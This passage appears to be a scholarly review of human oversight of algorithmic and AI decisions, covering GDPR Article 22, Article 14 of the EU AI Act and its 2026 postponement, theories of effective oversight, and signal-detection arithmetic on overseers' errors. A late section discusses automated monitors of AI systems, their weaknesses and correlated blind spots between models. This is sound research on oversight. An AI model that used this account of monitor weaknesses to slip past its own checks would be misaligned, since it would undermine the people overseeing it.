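Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why somebody who satisfies Article 22 may still be a poor overseer. A person can act as a gate, so that no decision takes effect without them, or as a switch, able to change or stop decisions that otherwise go ahead by default. These roles correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, and the lender's employee is one, however little attention they pay. Baum and Laux argue that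 the EU's later AI Act requires a switch, meaning somebody able and prepared to intervene. An engineer who monitors 10,000 automatic loan decisions a day and can halt the software might meet that requirement. Each of those decisions would still be solely automated under Article 22, so complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

### What 41 policies assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Some allow a public body to use an algorithm as long as officials remain free to ignore it. Others require meaningful human involvement, for example that officials understand the algorithm and can override it.

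Green's first conclusion was that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's. The participants were members of the public rather than judges, but research on automation bias gives little reason to expect professionals to be immune.

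Some officials have done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. Green's conclusion therefore seems strongest for reviewers who see little apart from the algorithm's output.

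The second conclusion was that oversight requirements give a false sense of security and so help legitimise flawed algorithms. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court relied on the judges' freedom to disagree with the score and ordered that they receive written warnings about its limits. That freedom helped make the score legally acceptable, but it does little to protect defendants if judges cannot tell when a score is wrong. A vendor or agency can also blame the official when something goes wrong, which puts the official in what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

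This second claim is harder to establish from a survey of policies. Wisconsin might have kept using risk scores whatever the court said about discretion. If so, the human role would have changed the justification more than the outcome.

Green proposed shifting the burden of proof from critics of an algorithm to the agency that wants to use it. The agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for the kind of decision involved and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A benefits office, for example, might give caseworkers old applications with some recommendations it knew to be wrong, and count how many they caught. If they caught few, the office could not cite their review as a safeguard.

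Other scholars have accepted much of the criticism but drawn different conclusions. Johann Laux argued in 2023 that the weakness of individual overseers is a reason to design oversight better. He proposed six principles to help institutions plan for overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit the power of officials they do not fully trust. Also in 2023, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticised lawmakers for assuming that a person and a machine together will combine the strengths on each side of the Fitts list. But they pointed out that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating the people affected with dignity or taking responsibility. An official who never corrects a score might still help an applicant who needs someone to listen, and counting the errors the official catches would not measure that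 help.

Green's proposal would also take time and money, and an agency could conduct a public consultation as superficially as a human review. Legislators have mostly continued to require human reviewers. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government.

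### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains a much more detailed requirement. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as education, hiring, credit and asylum. The act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

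Article 14 has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second sets the purpose of this oversight, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

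The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Researchers had already documented difficulties with each item.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | People miss rare faults |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | People who know that a system is imperfect still follow its mistakes |
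| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A plausible explanation can discourage checking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The overseer may have too little time or information to disagree |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Some failures develop faster than a person can react |

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each person mistakenly accepts 20 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 percent. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. Similar-looking faces may fool both people, so the true figure would probably be in between. If EU or national law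 treats two checks as disproportionate, it can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment and might miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Article 14 mentions only the first concern, although Bainbridge had treated the second as equally serious.

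The clause on automation bias applies to providers, who control the interface and the instructions. But deployers control workload, time pressure and training, which also affect how much people rely on a system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to address the bias as far as they can. Otherwise, if a hospital gave a radiologist ten seconds per scan, the provider would be responsible for a problem that no interface can fix.

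A warning about automation bias may also make people reject too much good advice. In 2024 Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker analysed oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists had long used to study the signals people miss on watch. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer catches 30 of the 50 and mistakenly overturns 48 of the 950 correct ones. After a warning, the overseer becomes more suspicious but no better at recognising errors, so sensitivity (d′) stays at about 1.9 and only the criterion changes. If the overseer now catches 38 wrong recommendations, the theory predicts about 112 mistaken reversals. The overseer catches eight more errors but mistakenly overturns 64 more correct recommendations, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than eight times as much harm as a mistaken reversal.

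Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have accepted this drawback to keep people in charge, since overreliance is the only bias it named. But an applicant who loses a job because a recruiter distrusted a correct recommendation is also harmed.

A provider can also avoid Article 14 by judging that its own system poses no significant risk, for example because it only compares a decision a person has already made with earlier ones. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the person may then change a sound decision to match the software's output. However, a system in one of the sensitive areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles individuals, as most software for scoring job or loan applicants does.

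### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act just before the first duties were due to start. The reason given in its preamble is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the dates changed as follows.

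| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick adds that a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software released in 2027 for years without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. The provider would also have a reason to avoid major changes, including those that would make the software easier to oversee.

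The amendment also weakened a training duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it. They will still need trained overseers for high-risk systems once the postponed duties take effect.

### Testing whether oversight works

A provider that breaches Article 14 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For most companies, the limit is the higher of the two. An authority would first have to prove the breach, which is difficult when the duty is to enable an overseer to "remain aware" of something.

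Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph about automation bias in the user manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without checking what it achieves. An authority would then have to look for actual automation bias, which a single decision seldom reveals. A recruiter who takes 20 seconds to approve the software's rejection of a good applicant may have relied on the software too much, or may have disliked the application anyway.

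An experiment could distinguish these explanations. The employer would add applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to a recruiter's work, and have other recruiters judge the same applications without the software. If the recruiters without the software made far fewer mistakes, the software would be the likely cause of the difference. Skitka and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their 1999 flight experiment. But small tests are imprecise. A recruiter who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate from 36 to 81 percent. With 120 catches out of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent, but preparing 200 convincing false cases is a lot of work. The AI Act does not set a pass mark, so an authority would still have to decide whether catching 60 percent of errors counts as effective oversight.

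It can also be unclear what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues discuss a hiring system whose provider treats the results as unfair if the selection rate for any group is below 80 percent of the highest rate. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interviews:

(3 / 10) ÷ (4 / 10) = 0.75.

By the provider's standard, this is unfair. Yet inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. The overseer also has to consider European discrimination law, which has relied more on the context of each case than on statistics. If the provider, the employer and a court disagree about whether the shortlist was fair, nobody can say whether an overseer who approved it missed an error. This problem is much smaller for face recognition, where a match is either right or wrong and investigators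 can often find out which.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had learned about automation bias and use the system's records to see how long they spent on each decision. Such evidence can show that a workload was impossible, but it is less useful against an overseer who spends two minutes on every case and still defers to the software each time.

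Companies would normally turn to a harmonised standard for guidance. A provider that follows this kind of technical document is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the European standards bodies have been drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The delay in this work was one reason for the 2026 amendment.

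Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to current research on automation bias, so that companies have to keep up with new findings. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be best, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such expensive tests for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A company could complete such a checklist and still have overseers who miss most errors. Standards bodies could reduce that risk by requiring providers to test each product once with trained users, and deployers to repeat a shorter version under their own working conditions.

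## Theories of effective oversight, 2018 to 2026

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective but does not define "effective". Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to define it. Some of their theories describe what an overseer must know and be able to do, while others concern the overseer's place in the process or the harm that oversight prevents.

### Meaningful human control

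The earliest of these theories came out of a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force. Many diplomats and scholars accepted the principle, but nobody had worked out what it required of engineers. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still describes the term as vague and contested in law.

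Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information to control anything. The paper proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts they depend on, so it would behave differently if either were different. A program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this test. It gave the right answers by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a commander who wants to spare civilians does not control a weapon that recognises them by some accidental feature.

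Tracing requires that at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. Responsibility can rest on earlier choices, as when a drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is responsible for it because they chose to drink. The condition can fail even when everyone means well, because different people may hold different parts of the necessary understanding. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

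Uber's test car in Tempe arguably failed both conditions. Everyone involved wanted it to avoid pedestrians, but the software did not respond properly to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before braking, assuming the driver would be watching. If the engineers thought the driver was responsible for avoiding a crash, and she did not know how much the software depended on her, then nobody had both kinds of understanding.

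The theory explains how a company can put a person beside a machine and still leave nobody in control. It also allows control from a distance. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. But control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is therefore clearly to blame.

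The theory is less helpful for the operator who has to take over. A system that tracks human reasons well seldom needs anyone to step in, so its operator gets less practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask designers to find out whether people are able and motivated to do their part, and to change training and licensing if they are not. They also argue that a pilot should check in advance whether the cockpit will allow a proper response in an emergency, and that designers must make this check possible. None of these requirements specifies how much skill an operator needs.

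It is also unclear how widely people accept the two conditions. The health care review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found tracing in 17 of the records it examined and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that a person overseeing a system is effective only if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to one of Bainbridge's plant operators on a quiet night shift. A pipe has started to leak, and the automatic controller is masking the leak by pumping harder.

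| Condition | What it means | The plant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | Mostly holds: the operator can shut the plant down, but may no longer be able to steady it by hand |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Fails: the pressure gauge looks normal, and the operator has no current picture of the plant |
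| Self-control | The person can decide on any available action and carry it out | Doubtful: after hours without an event, attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests | Usually holds |

An overseer's causal power has to be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. The operator's stop button works, but it is no use to someone who does not know there is a leak. A company can therefore comply with an instruction to "add a human" by adding a button, and gain almost nothing.

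Sterz and colleagues classify boredom as a lack of self-control. They have in mind a job so dull that a normal person cannot help losing concentration, such as overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles when almost nothing happens. A driver who chooses to stream a show at the wheel does have self-control, at least when making that choice.

The table has no row for lost skill because Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence out of the definition, since it works through the other conditions. An operator whose manual adjustments would make the temperature swing has less causal power than the control panel appears to provide. Forgetting how the process behaves reduces an operator's epistemic access.

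The first three conditions together are also their definition of moral responsibility. If the operator could not have known about the leak, the operator was not responsible for failing to stop it. Managers who knew that the controller could hide leaks, and could have installed an alarm on the pump, may well have been responsible. By this definition, a moral crumple zone is unfair because the blame falls on someone who did not meet the conditions for deserving it.

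Overseers can also fail because of their intentions. Bainbridge described operators who switched their plant to manual control when no manager was there, and they may have wanted something to do. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who might override a system in order to feel needed. Holding overseers accountable for their decisions may make them pay closer attention, but if every override requires a report, they may let an error pass to avoid writing one.

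The four conditions are a useful checklist for finding out why a particular overseer failed, but they do not remove the irony that a reliable machine weakens its overseer. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that when a system works well, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks, which reduces their epistemic access. They also leave open how much of each condition is enough, so two inspectors could apply the list to the same control room and disagree.

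### Handover, error detection and synergy

A group of 20 researchers who met at a 2025 seminar in Germany shifted the emphasis from the overseer's abilities to results. Their framework, presented in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, an alert and well-informed overseer who does not reduce harm is not effective.

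The framework describes three ways to achieve this, in order of how demanding they are. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans:

- In a handover, the AI breaks down or reaches the limit of its competence, and a radiologist takes over.
- In error detection, the AI keeps working, and the radiologist notices when it has missed a bleed and decides whether to overrule it.
- In synergy, the radiologist overrules the AI when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, so that together they can do better than either would alone.

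These aims correspond to the takeover that worried Bainbridge, the monitoring that Mackworth studied, and the hope behind the Fitts list that people and machines would combine their strengths. The order of difficulty makes sense for a radiologist who is told that the AI has stopped and can read the scan without hurry. It makes less sense for a pilot. The crew of Air France 447 only had to take over, and a clear signal told them that the autopilot had disconnected, but their task was far harder than checking a scan at a desk. How demanding each aim is depends on how much time the person has and how well they have kept up with events.

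Synergy is difficult because people most need help where the machine is least able to give it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that were passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, where human correction was necessary, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

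Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects one report works in the real-time layer. A safety officer in the systemic layer may notice over several months that the AI is getting worse and can have it retrained. A compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. People in the real-time layer can report problems to the others, so they do not have to fix everything alone.

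For each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the necessary information is available, whether the overseer will notice it and interpret it correctly, whether the overseer is able to intervene, and whether intervention is feasible at that moment. They turned these questions into a form and tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the form revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. The form can therefore expose badly organised oversight, but nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use it catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues also describe the loss of expertise through reliance on AI as a central dilemma. They call for investment in training but do not claim to have solved the problem.

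### Deciding and correcting

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguished overseers who take part in making a decision from those who can only correct it. Baum and Laux later turned this into a test of whether the process can produce a decision without the person. They call the person's role constitutive if it cannot, as with a gate, and corrective if it can, as with a switch.

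The test applies to one decision at a time, so the same person can be in both positions. The driver of an automated car may have to approve each lane change, while the car chooses its route unless the driver objects. This matters because an employer may ask someone to oversee a process while also relying on them to keep it running. For example, a recruiter may have to find the best candidates and also ensure that the selection is fair. These duties conflict if correcting an unfair shortlist means adding people who seem less suitable.

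An overseer can correct a system at three points. In synchronous correction, the overseer can step in before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous correction, the overseer reviews past decisions to improve later ones. In anticipatory correction, the overseer sets limits in advance and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for a similar role, in which a person sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

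Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone can decide beforehand how sensitive the brakes should be. Bainbridge had concluded that engineers must automate the response to very fast failures. Anticipatory oversight keeps a human role in such systems by having people set limits in advance. But people can set limits only for situations they have foreseen, so the designer's mistakes, the first of Bainbridge's ironies, become more important.

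Baum and Laux use Bainbridge's argument to explain why a person's job does not get easier when they no longer approve each decision and only intervene when needed. They still have to stay alert, but have lost the activity that helped them do so.

They also ask whether the overseer could have reached the same judgment without the machine. Their example is a clinician who has worked with an AI warning system in intensive care for so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but judges it partly by standards learned from it, so more careful checking might not reveal an error that both now make.

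### When an overseer adds more errors than they remove

None of these theories predicts how many errors an overseer will catch. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory for this, with the machine's errors as the signals. Like someone watching a radar screen, an overseer has a sensitivity (how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs) and a criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting an error).

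Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1 percent are wrong. An overseer catches 70 percent of the errors but also overrides 5 percent of the correct decisions. The table below shows the results if every override of a correct decision produces a wrong one. The second column is for a system that makes a tenth as many errors.

| | System wrong in 1% of cases | System wrong in 0.1% of cases |
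|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without the overseer | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the overseer removes | 70 | 7 |
| Errors the overseer adds | 495 | about 500 |
| Wrong decisions with the overseer | 525 | about 503 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 12% | 1.4% |

The overseer removes 70 errors but adds 495, because the machine makes 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. Reducing the machine's errors tenfold hardly changes the final total, since the overseer introduces nearly all the errors that remain. To break even, the overseer would have to override no more than 0.7 percent of correct decisions with the original machine, and 0.07 percent with the improved one.

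This assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. In many jobs a false override is cheap, for instance because it only sends an application to a colleague for another look. If a wrong decision costs *L*, a false override costs *F*, and the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, this overseer is worth having when

*p* × 0.70 × *L* > (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × *F*.

For the overseer to prevent more harm than they cause, a wrong decision must therefore cost at least 7 times as much as a false override with the less reliable system, and 71 times as much with the more reliable one. If a wrong decision costs $1,000 and a false override costs $10, the overseer of the less reliable system prevents $70,000 of harm and causes $4,950. The overseer of the more reliable system prevents $7,000 of harm and causes about $5,000, which leaves about $2,000 to pay for reading 10,000 decisions.

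Overseers can also change how suspicious they are. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as a threshold. The overseer should intervene when the evidence is at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *L*)

times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. In the first case, if both errors do equal harm, the threshold is 99. On the usual assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the same overseer would then remove about 15 errors and add 7. If a false override costs a hundredth as much as a wrong decision, the threshold falls to about 1. The overseer should then catch 86 errors and accept almost 1,400 false overrides. Neither "intervene more" nor "intervene less" is good advice without knowing these costs.

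The formula also changes how to interpret the old vigilance experiments, which found that people become less willing to report signals when signals are rare. That response is right if false alarms and misses do equal harm, but wrong if a miss could destroy the plant.

The 70 percent in this example may be too high. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, where some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments. If 1 percent of 10,000 assessments were wrong, someone who overrode the AI whenever they disagreed would remove 44 errors and add 990. The experts often kept their own ratings, and whether the AI was right had little effect on how often they revised them. They revised 21 percent of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17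 percent after seeing a correct assessment.

A test of overseers that counts only the errors they catch will select the wrong people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that such a test "rewards suspicion", since anyone can get full marks by rejecting everything. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change.

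Signal detection theory explains how adding a human overseer can worsen the performance of a good automated system. But it takes the overseer's sensitivity as given and does not explain how to preserve it in someone who sees only one error in a thousand decisions.

### Can better design rescue the individual overseer?

Some researchers believe that most overseers fail because their jobs are badly designed, and that better-designed jobs would let them succeed. Others would instead move the duty of oversight to teams, institutions or other machines.

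Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three experts a typical oversight job. An AI model had graded 82 answers to test questions, and the experts had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as finding the AI's weaknesses and checking there, or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. They wanted a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job satisfaction to make twelve recommendations for interfaces.

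The best argument for this approach is that few organisations have seriously tried it. Most give overseers too much material with too little useful information in it, then blame human nature when they miss errors. Some changes do work. People who experienced failures in training checked a machine's advice more thoroughly, and those who had to decide before seeing the advice accepted less of it when it was bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the underlying irony as "Oversight degrades the overseer", but concludes that developers should design systems around the limits of human attention from the start and help overseers maintain their skills.

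People may also notice problems that machines miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments run by a scientist and several AI agents, in which the scientist caught only 12, 12 and 26 percent of the agents' errors. But the agents mostly looked for problems in code and logs, whereas the scientist looked at whether the results made physical sense. For example, the scientist saw that measurements stayed on a 0.05-millimetre grid although the minimum step was set to 0.01 millimetres, and an agent then found the fault in the program. Human oversight can be valuable even when it catches few errors, if nobody else would have caught them.

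The evidence that better interfaces improve accuracy is thin. Faas and colleagues asked people what they needed but did not test whether the resulting designs helped them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such an interface is useful if time is the main problem, but it does harm if the extra confidence leads people to check less.

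Rare errors also make it harder for design to improve oversight. The overseer in the example has a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 2.2. To break even on the more reliable system while still catching 70 percent of its errors, that person would need a sensitivity of about 3.7, assuming missed errors and false overrides do equal harm. No study described here has produced an improvement close to that size. Design is more promising where errors are common or false overrides do little harm.

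### Moving the duty to teams and institutions

Laux based his six principles for fallible overseers partly on the work of the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust. The principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. Like Green, he wants to solve the problem through institutions instead of expecting more of individuals.

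Collective decisions can greatly reduce false overrides. In the example with 100 errors, the first overseer flags 70 wrong decisions and 495 correct ones. If a second person with the same abilities reviews these 565 cases, and an override takes effect only when both agree, the pair removes 49 errors and adds about 25, provided their mistakes are independent. Overrides then remove about twice as many errors as they add, whereas a single overseer added about seven times as many as they removed. This requires 565 extra reviews. With the more reliable system, the pair would still remove only 5 errors and add 25.

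But the second person may defer to the first, and then most of the 495 mistakes return. Sharing a duty can also mean that nobody performs it, the danger Gaube and colleagues found in the hiring case.

Institutions have a clearer advantage in finding patterns. In the hiring example discussed by Laux and Ruschemeier, an overseer who sees the system select three of ten women and four of ten men cannot tell whether the difference is due to unfairness or chance. If a review of a year's applications shows that the system selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Such a review requires the records and enough time, but not exceptional attention.

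An institution, like an individual overseer, needs causal power. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

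Institutional review is also slow. If a regulator discovers in March that a system wrongly refused benefits in January, the finding protects later applicants but not those already refused. A plant operator facing a pressure rise has no time to consult a committee.

### Automated checks, and who checks them

Automated checks are attractive because they are fast and not subject to boredom. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful AI system. Checking a few actions carefully may be enough to prevent harm in the average case, but would miss rare failures. A cheaper AI system could examine far more actions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that relying too heavily on people would defeat the purpose of using powerful AI systems.

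Automation can also determine which cases people review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. In its basic version, AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect and human reviewers correct 80 percent of those, so 64 percent of detectable errors are corrected. Some kinds of error are undetectable to the AI however well it works, so the simulation also considers keeping ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, which makes the system less dependent on the AI.

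But a checker that is cheap to run is usually weaker than the system it checks, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges. This recreates Bainbridge's "impossible task", with a machine in place of the human operator. Automated checkers can also reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI models that were checking compliance work. Showing the models an elaborate record of how someone had done the work did not make them miss more errors, but it made some of them confidently reject work that was correct. In signal detection terms, the record changed the models' criterion but not their sensitivity.

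Adding a second automated checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose one checker misses a share *a* of errors and another misses a share *b*. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*ab* + ρ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

If one checker misses 10 percent of errors, another misses 20 percent, and their misses are independent, 2 percent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 5 percent get past both. If the weaker checker misses every error that the better one misses, 10 percent get past both, and the weaker checker adds nothing.

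*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 when pairs of AI models judged the same claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove their shared blind spot. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, because the readings were more accurate, not more independent. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

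Adding a third model to check the second would introduce the same weakness, so the final check has to be something other than a model's judgment. For some properties, a simple rule is enough. For example, a program can verify that a payment went to the account on file without judging whether the applicant deserved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such checks for properties that do not require judgment, and an additional human review for decisions with serious consequences.

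Where judgment is necessary, people can test the checker instead of repeating its work. Reviewing a random sample of decisions is slow when errors are rare. If one in 1,000 approved decisions is wrong, a person who recognises every error they see still has a 74 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 300, and would have to examine about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Planting 100 known errors among the decisions gives a rough estimate, within a single day, of how many the checker misses.

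Planted errors, like Bainbridge's simulators, cannot cover kinds of mistake that nobody has anticipated. To find those, someone still has to examine a random sample of ordinary decisions, follow up complaints from the people affected, and be able to judge a decision without the machine's help.

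## Overseeing generative AI and software agents, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code in response to a written request, called a prompt. Someone who uses one to write a report or a program spends less time writing and more time specifying the work and judging the result. In *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues compared this change with the one Bainbridge described in control rooms, to explain why some users were losing time with tools meant to save it.

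In one study they reviewed, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. Copilot users had to repair code they had not written, and had less sense of where the mistakes might be than with their own code. Users of generative AI also had new work, such as wording prompts and adapting the output, and sometimes had to abandon their usual way of working. Manufacturing designers, for example, had to specify parameters in advance instead of refining a design step by step. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) analysed articles and online discussions by designers of websites and apps. Most of these designers were optimistic about AI, but some doubted that it saved time once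 they had verified its work.

Simkute and colleagues also found that assistants helped most with easy tasks and could make hard ones harder, for instance by showing several long suggestions to someone who was already stuck. Much of their evidence comes from small studies of early code-completion tools, and some of it is out of date. An AI agent can now edit files, run commands and test a program over many steps, so its user no longer has to deal with a suggestion on every line. But users have moved much further from producing work to judging it.

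Agents have also spread quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which 31 percent of developers used them in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. The AI company Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If agents let a team write ten times as much code, someone who used to spend half an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need five hours a day to read it all at the same speed.

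### What differs from a control room

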